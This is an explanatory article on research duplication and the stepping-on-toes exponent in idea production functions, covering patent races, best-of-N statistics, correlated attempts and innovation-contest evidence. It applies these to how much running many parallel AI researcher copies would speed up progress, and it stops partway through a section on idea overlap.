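# Duplication and diminishing returns among parallel researchers, human and AI

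## What it means for researchers to step on each other's toes

In the economics of growth, the stepping-on-toes effect is the loss of output per researcher when more researchers work at the same time. Two laboratories working on the same problem at the same time usually make less than twice the progress of one, because some of their work overlaps, people spend time keeping each other informed, and some steps have to wait for others. Economists measure the loss with the duplication exponent λ (lambda), the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when simultaneous research effort rises by 1%. At λ = 1 there is no loss, and lower values mean a greater loss.

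The exponent long mattered mainly to people who study economic growth, but it now matters to forecasts of AI as well. AI companies already use their own systems to speed up AI research, and a company that can run one capable AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. How much the copies would speed up research depends partly on λ, and on whether researchers with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and the same knowledge get in each other's way more or less than people do.

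### Why a second discovery is unlike a second factory

The effect arises because ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the example of a firm that makes computer chips. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory identical to the first, with identical machines and workers, but both factories can use the same chip design.

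Doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress. Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a manufacturer who doubles all inputs can at least double output by doing the same thing twice. If two research teams do the same work, they produce two copies of one blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Discoveries are non-rival, meaning that a million people can use the same one, so nobody needs it to be made again. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks in parallel and combine the results.

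Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe two ways that researchers duplicate each other's work. Duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers who don't know of each other find the same improvement in inkjet printing. It can also be deliberate, as in a patent race for a more powerful chip, where each firm knows that its rivals are running the same programme but runs its own anyway because the first to finish gets the patent. In their model, a small firm that doubles its research can expect to double its discoveries, so its own returns look constant even though the average productivity of research across the economy falls slightly. When Jones and Williams fitted the model to data, they still found that a market economy typically does too little research. It did too much only if duplication was extreme and interest rates were very high.

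### The idea production function

The equation behind most of this work goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the growth models of the time, a rising number of researchers made growth itself speed up without end, and the record of the industrial countries did not bear that out. Jones changed the equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology, the idea production function. In the form that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses for AI research, it reads:

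Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For an economy this is the stock of productive ideas. For AI it might be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment.
- R is research effort at that same moment, in the simplest case the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
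- λ is the duplication exponent, above 0 and usually no higher than 1.
- β (beta), also above 0, is the fishing-out effect: the rise in difficulty of new ideas as technology advances, however many researchers there are at one time.

Many papers write φ (phi) for the exponent on A, so that φ = 1 − β. Others divide both sides by A and work with the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). These are all the same equation, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, acknowledges switching between them. The φ version is useful because the sign of φ shows whether past discoveries, on balance, help researchers produce new ones (positive) or get in the way (negative).

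With A fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by ten raises the rate of progress by a factor of 10^λ, which is 10 if λ is 1, about 5.6 if λ is 0.75 and about 2.5 if λ is 0.4. At 0.4, the average member of a group of ten gets a quarter as much done as a researcher working alone, and the tenth adds only about a tenth of what the first did. The gap between exponents grows with the number of researchers, from modest with two to very large with a thousand.

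| Number of researchers | Rate of progress at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.75 | at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 16 |

### Too many at once, or too late

λ and β are easy to confuse because both make research less productive as it expands. Jones's 2004 chapter illustrates β with a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each new fish may be harder to catch than the last, even for someone fishing alone. λ concerns how many anglers fish at the same time, since they can tangle their lines even while the pond is still full.

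The equation separates the effect of λ from that of β. One researcher working for ten years and ten equally good researchers working for one year both supply ten researcher-years. Tadepalli integrates the equation to show that the advance in technology depends on the sum of R^λ over time, so the lone researcher accumulates 10 units and the group accumulates 10^λ. If λ is 0.4, the group has about 2.5 units after its year and needs about four years to get as far as the lone researcher does in ten. If λ is 1, the group needs only one year. The value of β doesn't affect this comparison, because progress from a given starting point to a given end point gets harder by the same amount for both.

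Either effect can occur without the other. A lone researcher has nobody to duplicate, but if β is above zero, each further 1% improvement still takes longer than the last. If β were zero, a 1% improvement would never get harder, but ten researchers with λ = 0.4 would still progress only 2.5 times as fast as one.

Historical data don't separate the effect of duplication from that of ideas getting harder to find. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Jones's 2021 paper reports that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s, and derives a β of about 0.2 from this. But those researchers were also working in parallel. If λ was below 1, duplication wasted some of the added effort, and ideas were getting harder to find at a slower rate than that β implies. When technology grows at a steady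 rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology, so we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the historical record. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1.

An economy's long-run growth depends on λ and β only through their ratio, so for many purposes economists did not need a separate value of λ. But in the first weeks after a sudden jump in the number of researchers, technology has hardly advanced, so β has not had time to matter and λ alone determines the gain.

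### Five channels inside one exponent

Anything that makes a larger group less productive per head at a given moment lowers λ, not only the repeated work that the word "duplication" suggests. At least five things have this effect.

The most obvious form is repeated work, as with the inkjet researchers, or two teams that run the same failed experiment because neither heard of the other's failure. How much work is repeated depends on how many promising ideas researchers can see and how well they know what others are trying.

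Coordination cost is the effort that goes into dividing tasks, communicating and merging results. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. According to Trammell, a large population of AI researchers would have to make plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and integrate what they find. A group can usually reduce repetition by putting more effort into coordination.

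In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before it. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers with today's tools will finish within ten minutes. In AI research, some of the computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more runs in parallel but don't make any one of them shorter.

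Average talent may fall as a field grows. If the ablest people joined first, later recruits will on average contribute less. When R is a simple headcount, this lowers λ even if no one has stepped on anyone's toes. Adjusting R for the quality of effort keeps a fall in talent out of λ. Jones notes in the 2021 paper that research has missed many gifted people, including women inventors and people in China and India before those countries developed, and a field that found them could grow without its average talent falling. Adjusting for quality also puts every researcher on a single scale. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible.

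Finally, researchers share scarce inputs, and in AI the main one is computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory doubles its staff but keeps the same chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Here too, what λ includes depends on how R is defined. If R combines people and chips, doubling R doubles both, and λ does not include this loss. It is unclear how far better or more numerous researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues review an attempt to measure this, but its results were inconclusive.

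An exponent estimated from data combines all of these losses that were present, and their mix matters when the researchers change. Suppose, for illustration, that time spent coordinating reduces the working time of R researchers to R^0.9, and that overlap reduces their useful work to that amount raised to the power of 0.8. The exponents multiply to 0.72, so a thousand researchers do the work of about 145. Without the coordination losses they would do the work of about 250, and without the overlap, about 500. Someone who knows only the combined exponent can't tell which of these improvements is possible. Data from competing firms also include effort wasted in patent races, which teams within a single laboratory have no reason to run. AI copies would change the mix again. They don't need years of training, and their average talent doesn't fall as their number rises, but they would have to wait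 for experiments with many sequential steps, just as people do.

### The exponent at the margin and over a whole range

λ may also vary even when the researchers themselves stay the same. It is an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the local slope of output against input on logarithmic axes. If λ is constant, going from one researcher to two brings the same percentage gain in output as going from one million to two million. Economists usually write the Jones equation with a constant λ, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this isn't required and drop the assumption.

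If the slope can vary, "the value of λ" can mean two things. The marginal λ is the percentage gain from adding 1% more researchers at the group's present size. The whole-range λ is the single exponent that would connect two distant points, such as one researcher and a thousand, however the slope varies between them.

An invented example shows how much the marginal λ and the whole-range λ can differ. Suppose a tenth of a project's work is strictly serial and the rest divides perfectly among any number of people. For a lone researcher, the marginal λ is 0.9. With nine researchers, the project runs five times as fast as with one, and the marginal λ is 0.5. With a thousand, it runs 9.9 times as fast as with one, and the marginal λ is about 0.01, while the whole-range λ from one to a thousand is 0.33. An economist who estimated λ from the team's growth from one to nine would get about 0.73 and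 predict that a thousand researchers would be nearly 160 times as fast as one.

Real research is messier, but there is reason to expect the same direction. In a note credited to Trammell, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first take up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so that each further addition faces tasks that are harder to split. A constant exponent also gives absurd answers for very large teams. If a team needed a year to double the robot factory's productivity and λ were 0.75 at every scale, a team about two million times as large would do it in ten minutes.

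The slope could be steeper for small groups than any of this suggests. Jones's 2021 paper allows any positive λ, and two people with complementary skills may well achieve more than twice what either could alone, which would put the marginal λ above 1 while the group is small. An estimate of λ is therefore most reliable near the group sizes that produced it. The research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold over several decades, whereas a laboratory that replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI copies would have a thousand times as many researchers, perhaps within months.

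## Theory: patent races and researchers who choose the same project

Researchers can duplicate each other's work without any rivalry, simply by choosing projects without knowing what the others have chosen. Suppose a field has M equally good projects and each of n researchers picks one at random. One researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/M, so all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^n, which is close to e^(−n/M) when M is large. The expected number of different projects that somebody works on is therefore

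D = M(1 − e^(−n/M))

If 100 researchers each independently pick one of 100 projects at random, they cover about 63 projects. About 37 researchers duplicate a colleague's work, and as many projects go untouched. Adding another 100 researchers raises coverage only to about 87 projects.

If every project adds the same amount to progress, the marginal λ is x/(e^x − 1), where x = n/M is the number of researchers per project.

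| Researchers (100 projects) | Different projects covered | Marginal λ | Whole-range λ, from one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 87 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 95 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

As with the partly serial project, no single exponent describes this field.

The share of effort lost to duplication depends only on the ratio of researchers to projects. If finished projects open up new ones fast enough for M to grow in proportion to n, coverage does too, and adding researchers brings no diminishing returns. A sudden jump in the number of researchers leaves no time for new projects to open up. Suppose a thousand people face 10,000 possible projects, and a million AI copies replace those people. Coverage rises from about 950 projects to all 10,000, so a thousand times as many researchers make about 10.5 times the progress, which gives a λ of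 0.34 over the whole range. Better coordination would hardly help the million copies, since almost every project already has a researcher. Coordination helps most when researchers and projects are about equal in number. For example, 100 researchers who divided up 100 projects perfectly would cover all of them, instead of 63 without coordination.

Overlap is worse in practice because some projects are more attractive than others. If 80 of the 100 researchers choose among the same 20 fashionable projects and the other 20 researchers choose among the remaining 80, together they cover only about 37 projects. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2022) models a whole economy in which firms choose, without coordinating, from a limited stock of innovation projects. In the model, the lack of coordination leaves some innovations unmade and lowers the total amount of research that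 firms do.

### The patent race

Firms also duplicate each other knowingly, because each wants to be first. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, n identical firms pursue the same innovation, and each decides at the start how much to invest, x. The investment buys a rate of discovery, h(x). If h is 0.1 a year, the firm has roughly a 10% chance of success in each year that it is still trying, however long it has tried already. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, worth V on the day it is won, and the others get nothing. If the rivals' rates add up to a, the firm wins with probability h/(a + h). A later prize is worth less, so with an interest rate r the expected profit is

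V · h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

A firm that invests more brings the discovery forward, which benefits society, but it also reduces its rivals' chances of winning, which it has no reason to consider. Suppose two firms each have a discovery rate of 0.1, the interest rate is 5%, and the innovation is worth $100 million both to the winner and to society. Each firm's expected prize, before costs, is $40 million. If one firm doubles its rate, its expected prize rises to about $57 million and its rival's falls to about $29 million. The firm would pay up to $17 million for the extra speed, but society gains less than $6 million, because the other $11 million is a transfer from the rival.

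Loury concludes that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society. Free entry adds to the waste because firms keep joining the race until expected profit falls to zero, and by then there are too many.

Some of Loury's other results depend on his assumption that each firm pays everything at the start. In his model, an extra rival leads each firm to invest less. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, replace most of the initial payment with a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. An extra rival then leads each firm to spend more, partly because a crowded race is likely to be short, so a high rate of spending does not last long. Spending and entry are still excessive. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise find that competition in research can push innovation past the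 socially best level.

None of this requires a low λ. Firms in Loury's model make their discoveries independently, so at a given investment per firm, ten firms take on average a tenth as long as one to produce the first success. The extra firms' investment costs society more than the added speed is worth. Loury's assumption of random arrival favors parallel work, though, because it gives the research no minimum duration and no steps that every firm has to complete. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, point out that competitors often keep their results secret and have to go through the same intermediate steps, so doubling the number of competitors usually doesn't double the rate of discovery. In their model, the rate rises as m^(1−θ), where m is the number of researchers and θ is at least 0 and below 1. Within a single race, 1 − θ corresponds to λ.

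### When racing does not lead to too much research

The two-firm example assumed that the winner's prize equals the innovation's full value to society. If the innovation were worth $400 million to society but the prize stayed at $100 million, the faster research would bring society about $23 million, and the firm would still pay only $17 million for it. The race would then be too slow, even though each firm still ignored the harm to its rival.

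Some duplication is also worthwhile, because when nobody knows which attempt will succeed, a second one raises the chance that at least one does. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* takes this benefit into account and still finds that competition can lead to too much duplication. When different firms can discover different things, the entry of more firms can produce too much knowledge in total, even though each firm does less research than would be best for society.

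Duplication can end early if firms can see who is ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that in the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde and others, past research has no effect on the present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. Once progress accumulates, a follower gives up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has a way to jump past the leader. The losers therefore waste less effort the sooner they learn that they are behind.

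Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, model two firms that can each pursue a breakthrough by a traditional method or by an innovative one that may not work. If the firms are equally good at exploiting the new method, or if there is no patent protection, they behave exactly as a cartel would. Otherwise, they pursue the new method more than a cartel would.

### Why rivals choose similar projects

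The choice of method matters because two attempts are worth much more if they don't fail together. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) study two laboratories that each choose a project from a range. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the laboratory that produced it takes the whole reward. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the laboratories choose projects that are too similar.

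An invented example with simpler numbers shows why. Two laboratories use the same method, which has a 40% chance of working, and they succeed or fail together. If it works they split the prize, so each can expect 20% of it. If one of them switched to an unrelated method with a 20% chance, the probability that somebody succeeds would rise from 40% to 52%. But the laboratory that switched would then expect only 16% of the prize, while its rival would expect 36%, because the rival would often win alone. So neither switches, since all of the gain would go to its rival.

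Dasgupta and Maskin apply the result to academic scientists too, since they compete for priority much as firms compete for patents. They add that records of simultaneous discovery probably understate how much effort overlaps, because historians rarely hear about the people who tried the same thing and failed.

Theoretical models differ on whether competitors take too much or too little risk. Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that a market may take too little risk in research, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin find that under fairly broad conditions it takes too much. A gamble with a wide spread of outcomes gives a firm a better chance of beating a rival who has done well, and the firm again ignores the rival's loss.

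### Crowding into hot areas

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, laboratories are trying to solve the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani study how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among problems of different value. Because the total is fixed, there can't be too much research overall, but there can be too many researchers on some problems and too few on others.

In their simplest example, a researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. One problem is worth 3 and the other 1.5. If both researchers choose the more valuable problem, each expects half of 1/2 × 3, or 0.75. A researcher who switched to the other problem would expect only 3/8 × 1.5, or about 0.56, so both stay. Together they produce 1.5 in expectation, but they would produce about 1.69 if they split up. The second researcher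 on the more valuable problem expects to receive 0.75 but adds only 0.375 to the total, and the other 0.375 comes out of the colleague's share.

When many researchers choose among many problems, they move until the average reward per researcher is the same on every problem. The best allocation would instead equalise what one more researcher adds to each problem. The average reward divided by what one more researcher adds is 1 divided by the elasticity of discovery, and that elasticity is in effect the problem's marginal λ. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that if the elasticity is the same however many people work on a problem, this ratio is the same for every problem and researchers choose the best allocation. The constant λ of the standard growth equation is the special case in which this kind of crowding does no harm. If the elasticity falls as more people join, as in the random-choice model,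 the most attractive problems get too many researchers. The elasticity has to fall eventually, because the probability of solving a problem can't exceed 1.

The same bias can draw researchers towards easy problems as well as valuable ones. Patents don't correct it, because they give rights over solutions and nobody owns an open problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less popular lines of research instead.

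They also estimate that the best allocation yields at most about 20% more value than the market does. That maximum occurs only for one particular spread of values across problems, and the gap almost disappears when the values are very equal or very unequal. The loss may be far larger when researchers can move on to new problems, because they rush to solve the best ones and use up resources switching each time someone else solves theirs first. These are rough estimates based on an assumed distribution, and they measure lost value, not λ.

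### Can rewards for priority spread scientists out?

Philosophers of science view winner-take-all rewards more favourably. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the prestige and later ones get little or nothing. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) recounts that Michael Strevens, following Philip Kitcher, defends this rule by arguing that it gives scientists a reason to divide their labour efficiently.

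The priority rule, which credits only the first scientist to succeed, spreads scientists across methods more widely than giving full credit to everyone on a successful team, but still not widely enough. Suppose nine scientists are working on a method with a 60% chance of success, and nobody is working on a rival method with a 10% chance. A tenth scientist who joined the nine would have about a 6% chance of being first, and would do better working alone on the rival method. If everyone on a successful team got full credit, the tenth would join the nine. But the priority rule can also produce the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe. With only four scientists on the popular method, a newcomer would have a 12% chance of being first and would join them, even if the method needed no more people.

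The defence also assumes that scientists know roughly how many others are using each method. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research summary from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a criticism by Ryan Muldoon and a colleague, who found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the modelled scientists behave. They conclude that the models are too sensitive to their assumptions to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. *Novelty versus Replicability* argues that the rule also discourages scientists from replicating each other's findings. Such duplication can be useful, because a second team may find that the first result was wrong.

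### Duplication against spillovers

Whether an economy does too much research overall depends on how these losses compare with the benefits that researchers can't charge for. These benefits arise because other firms build on a discovery and customers often pay less for it than it is worth to them. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return.

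Denicolò and Zanchettin (2014), in *What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?*, show that a further effect, business stealing, cannot by itself cause too much research in the standard models, though many growth theorists thought it could tip the balance that way. Business stealing happens when a new product destroys the profits of the old one. The old leader's lost profit goes to consumers through lower prices, and consumers gain more than the old leader loses. Overinvestment can instead come from the stepping-on-toes effect, or from monopolists hiring too few production workers, which leaves labour too cheap for research firms. Denicolò and Zanchettin argue that these models always have too little research if λ is 1 and research uses ordinary output instead of scarce labour.

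Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, weigh duplication against spillovers without measuring either separately. They imagine that society moves one unit of output from consumption into research this year, then cuts next year's research by enough to return the stock of ideas to its old path. The extra consumption next year is the social return. This return depends on how research produces ideas and how ideas raise output. Patents, taxes and monopoly affect only how much research firms choose to do.

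Other economists had already estimated returns by comparing productivity growth across industries with their research spending. The estimates averaged about 28% for research in an industry's own field, and nearly 100% when they included benefits to industries that buy its products. Jones and Williams show that these estimates are slightly too low. The regressions have no term for duplication, but duplicated work adds nothing to productivity, so the measured return already reflects it. When λ is below 1 and research is expanding, growing congestion makes ideas more expensive to produce over time, and the regressions omit the resulting gain from producing them early. The true return is higher than the measured one by (1 − λ) times the growth rate of the economy.

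The best level of research spending, relative to the actual level, is then

measured return / (r − (1 − λ) · g)

where r is the return on ordinary investment and g is the economy's growth rate. With a measured return of 28% and r at 7%, the ratio is at least 4. In the published version, Jones and Williams (1998) put it at two to four or more. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, in which Jones and Williams set duplication beside three other distortions, points the same way.

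This is good evidence that spillovers outweigh duplication on average, if the regressions are sound. But it concerns applied research by firms, and an economy that does too little research in total can still have overcrowded fields. It also does little to narrow down λ. With growth of 3%, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the ratio only from 4 to about 5, so economists could recommend more research without knowing the exponent. The other models don't determine λ either. They explain why it should be below 1 and why it should fall as a field gets crowded, but the random-choice model can give any value between 0 and 1, depending on how many worthwhile projects researchers can see.

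## What many independent attempts are worth: the best draw and innovation contests

In the random-choice model, a second researcher on the same project adds nothing, which is right if both would reach the same result. But two chemists searching separately for a better battery electrolyte will usually find different ones, and a company that needs only one can use the better of the two. The value of the second chemist's work depends on how much results vary and how similar the two attempts are.

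### The expected best of N

Best-of-N means making N attempts at a task and keeping only the best. Suppose the quality of each attempt follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attempts are independent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, who use this model to explain results from teams of AI agents, give the expected quality of the best attempt as

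μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. So ten attempts gain 1.54σ over a single one, the next 90 add 0.97σ, and the next 900 add only 0.73σ. For very large N, a_N approaches √(2 ln N), which never stops rising but rises more and more slowly. Normal distributions have thin tails: about one attempt in 740 lands more than 3σ above the mean, and only about one in 32,000 lands more than 4σ above it.

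A simple model turns this into a value of λ. Suppose that in each round of research, N researchers separately try to improve the current design, their results are normally distributed around the current quality with standard deviation σ, and everyone then adopts the best one. Ten researchers gain 1.54σ a round and a thousand gain 3.24σ, so a hundred times as many researchers progress only 2.1 times as fast. This gives a λ of 0.16 over the whole range, falling from about 0.21 between 10 and 100 researchers to 0.11 between 100 and 1,000. If the researchers could combine all their improvements instead of keeping one, λ could be as high as 1.

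### Thin and heavy tails

For many kinds of research, a normal distribution understates the value of making more attempts. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) contrasts two extreme cases. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, further attempts add little once one has come close to 1. If values look like lottery winnings, the expected best grows almost in proportion to the number of tickets, because nearly all the value is in the grand prize.

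Many real distributions lie between these extremes and have a heavy tail, in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. The tail index γ measures how heavy the tail is, from 0 for a normal distribution to 1, where the mean becomes infinite, and beyond. For γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a large number of attempts by α multiplies the expected best by α^γ. In the model of research in rounds, γ then replaces λ. With γ at 0.4, a hundred times as many researchers would progress about 6.3 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times under the normal distribution.

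De Treville, Petty and Wager studied a European venture-capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. Its staff had no time to evaluate another 66 that looked interesting, so the firm turned them away. The researchers estimated the tail index, γ, from the money raised by 2,037 venture-backed American companies that went public between 1995 and 2011. Two methods gave about 0.4, and a less precise one gave 0.47. At 0.4, evaluating 9% more proposals would raise the value of the firm's portfolio by about 3.5%. For a fund of average size, that is about $5 million, at a cost of less than $500,000.

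Money raised on the stock market is only a rough guide to the value of research results, but the value of inventions seems to be heavy-tailed too. De Treville and colleagues cite Silverberg and Verspagen, who found heavy tails in both patent citations and the financial returns to innovation. Silverberg and Verspagen also warn that a curve that fits the bulk of such data well will often understate the tail, because the tail has so few observations.

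The tail also determines how many more attempts are worth making when each one becomes cheaper. Dahan and Mendelson, whose results de Treville and colleagues summarise, worked out how many product concepts a firm should test. In their thin-tailed case, the best number is b/c, where b measures the spread of values and c is the cost of a test. If the cost of a test halves, the firm should run twice as many tests and spend the same in total. With a heavier tail, of index 0.4, their formula implies that the firm should respond to the same halving by running about 3.2 times as many tests and spending about 60% more.

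### Attempts that resemble each other

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but people with the same training tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose every pair of attempts has the same correlation ρ. The quality of each attempt then has a shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a private part, which accounts for the rest. Choosing the best attempt can't improve the shared part, because every attempt has the same one. The private part has a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ), so the expected best is

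μ + σ · √(1−ρ) · a_N

At ρ = 0.5, a thousand attempts gain 0.71 × 3.24σ, or about 2.29σ. About 55 independent attempts would gain as much.

| Attempts | Gain if independent | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.9 | Independent attempts that match ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.09σ | 0.49σ | 4 to 5 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | 0.79σ | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 2.29σ | 1.03σ | 55 |

When the correlation between attempts is ρ = 0.9, a thousand attempts are worth only about four independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a million are worth about 2,000. The number of independent attempts that N correlated ones are worth grows roughly as N^(1−ρ) when N is large.

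A group of 55 researchers with unrelated approaches can therefore do as well as a thousand who think fairly alike. Researchers have directly measured whether copies of one AI model think more alike than people do, and the answer strongly affects how many copies are worth running. But in the model of research in rounds, a constant ρ slows small and large groups by the same proportion, so it lowers the speed of progress without changing λ.

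### When an attempt either works or fails

Some attempts have no degrees of quality. A proof is valid or it isn't. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts, about 63% with a hundred, and almost 100% with a thousand. While success is still unlikely, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, so the marginal λ is close to 1. It falls towards 0 as success becomes nearly certain.

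This formula is too optimistic when problems vary in difficulty and it is applied to their average success rate. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. If every problem had the same 10% chance, ten attempts at each would solve 65% of them and a hundred would solve practically all. But if the chance is 36% for a quarter of the problems, 3.6% for another quarter, 0.36% for another and 0.036% for the last, the average is still 10%, yet ten attempts at each problem solve only 33% of the set, a hundred solve 58% and a thousand solve 82%. The early attempts solve the easy problems, and each tenfold increase in attempts then solves roughly another quarter of the set.

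Shared mistakes also limit what extra attempts can add on a single problem. If there is a 40% chance that the method everyone uses can't work at all, no number of attempts will raise the chance of success above 60%. In the normal model, correlation slows the gains from extra attempts but doesn't cap them.

### Contests in which more people try less hard

Innovation contests show what happens when many people attempt the same problem. A firm publishes a problem, anyone may try to solve it, and the best solution wins a prize. Economists had mostly advised firms to limit entry, in some models to two contestants, because contestants with little chance of winning have little reason to work hard.

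Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that this advice overlooks the value of the best draw. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones, whereas a sales department wants every salesperson to do well. In their model, the quality of a solution depends on the contestant's expertise, effort and luck, and contestants always put in less effort when more of them enter. If the firm cares only about the best solution, open entry is still the best policy for searches for fresh ideas, where nobody knows what the firm will like, and for trial-and-error projects, where contestants run experiments and submit their best result. For routine engineering work, where expertise and effort decide the outcome, open entry is best only if expertise varies enough between contestants. If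 the firm cares about average quality instead, open entry isn't the best policy for any of the three kinds of project.

Open entry can be the best policy and still achieve very little. In the trial-and-error case, Terwiesch and Xu find that each of n contestants runs a number of experiments proportional to (n−1)/n². With a $10,000 prize and experiments that cost $100 each, two contestants run 25 experiments each, or 50 in total. Ten contestants run nine each, or 90 in total, and a hundred run about one each, or 99 in total. Fifty times as many people do only about twice as much work, because the prize covers the cost of only 100 experiments, however many people share them.

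Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas on TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems, and an automatic test suite scored the results. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Every room got the same problems, but some had fewer people because entrants didn't divide evenly or failed to turn up. This let Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem. They had 9,661 observations of groups working on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, and they adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

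Each extra contestant lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra chance of an exceptional result roughly offset the loss of effort.

The result depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or simple mathematics, and had a standard solution method. In one, contestants had to work out how many playing cards were needed to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted programs were correct. Other problems combined several fields. In one of those, contestants had to calculate the probability that a basketball team would reach a good scoring position and score. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a program that passed.

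Each extra contestant lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on single-field problems and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined fields. Going from 15 contestants to 20 would therefore lower the best score by about 27 points on the first kind of problem and raise it by about 11 on the second, compared with an average best score of 314. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should open contests to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain.

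A gain of 11 points from a third more people is small, but it could not have been very large even with no loss of effort, because going from 15 independent attempts to 20 adds only 0.13σ in the normal model. Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened with a hundred or a thousand contestants. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe effort directly, so they inferred it from scores. Since the time was fixed, "effort" here means how hard people concentrated, not how long they worked.

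Rivalry causes this loss of effort, which is separate from the problem of repeated work. People or AI copies who work for one employer and don't compete for a prize need not lose effort this way, but their attempts would still be correlated.

### How often people have the same idea

Contest scores don't show whether two contestants had the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured such overlap directly. They collected 1,368 ideas for new products and businesses from five groups of 47 to 63 students, some of them mid-career professionals. The students worked separately and usually submitted five ideas each. Raters read lists of about 75 ideas and marked which were similar and which were essentially identical.

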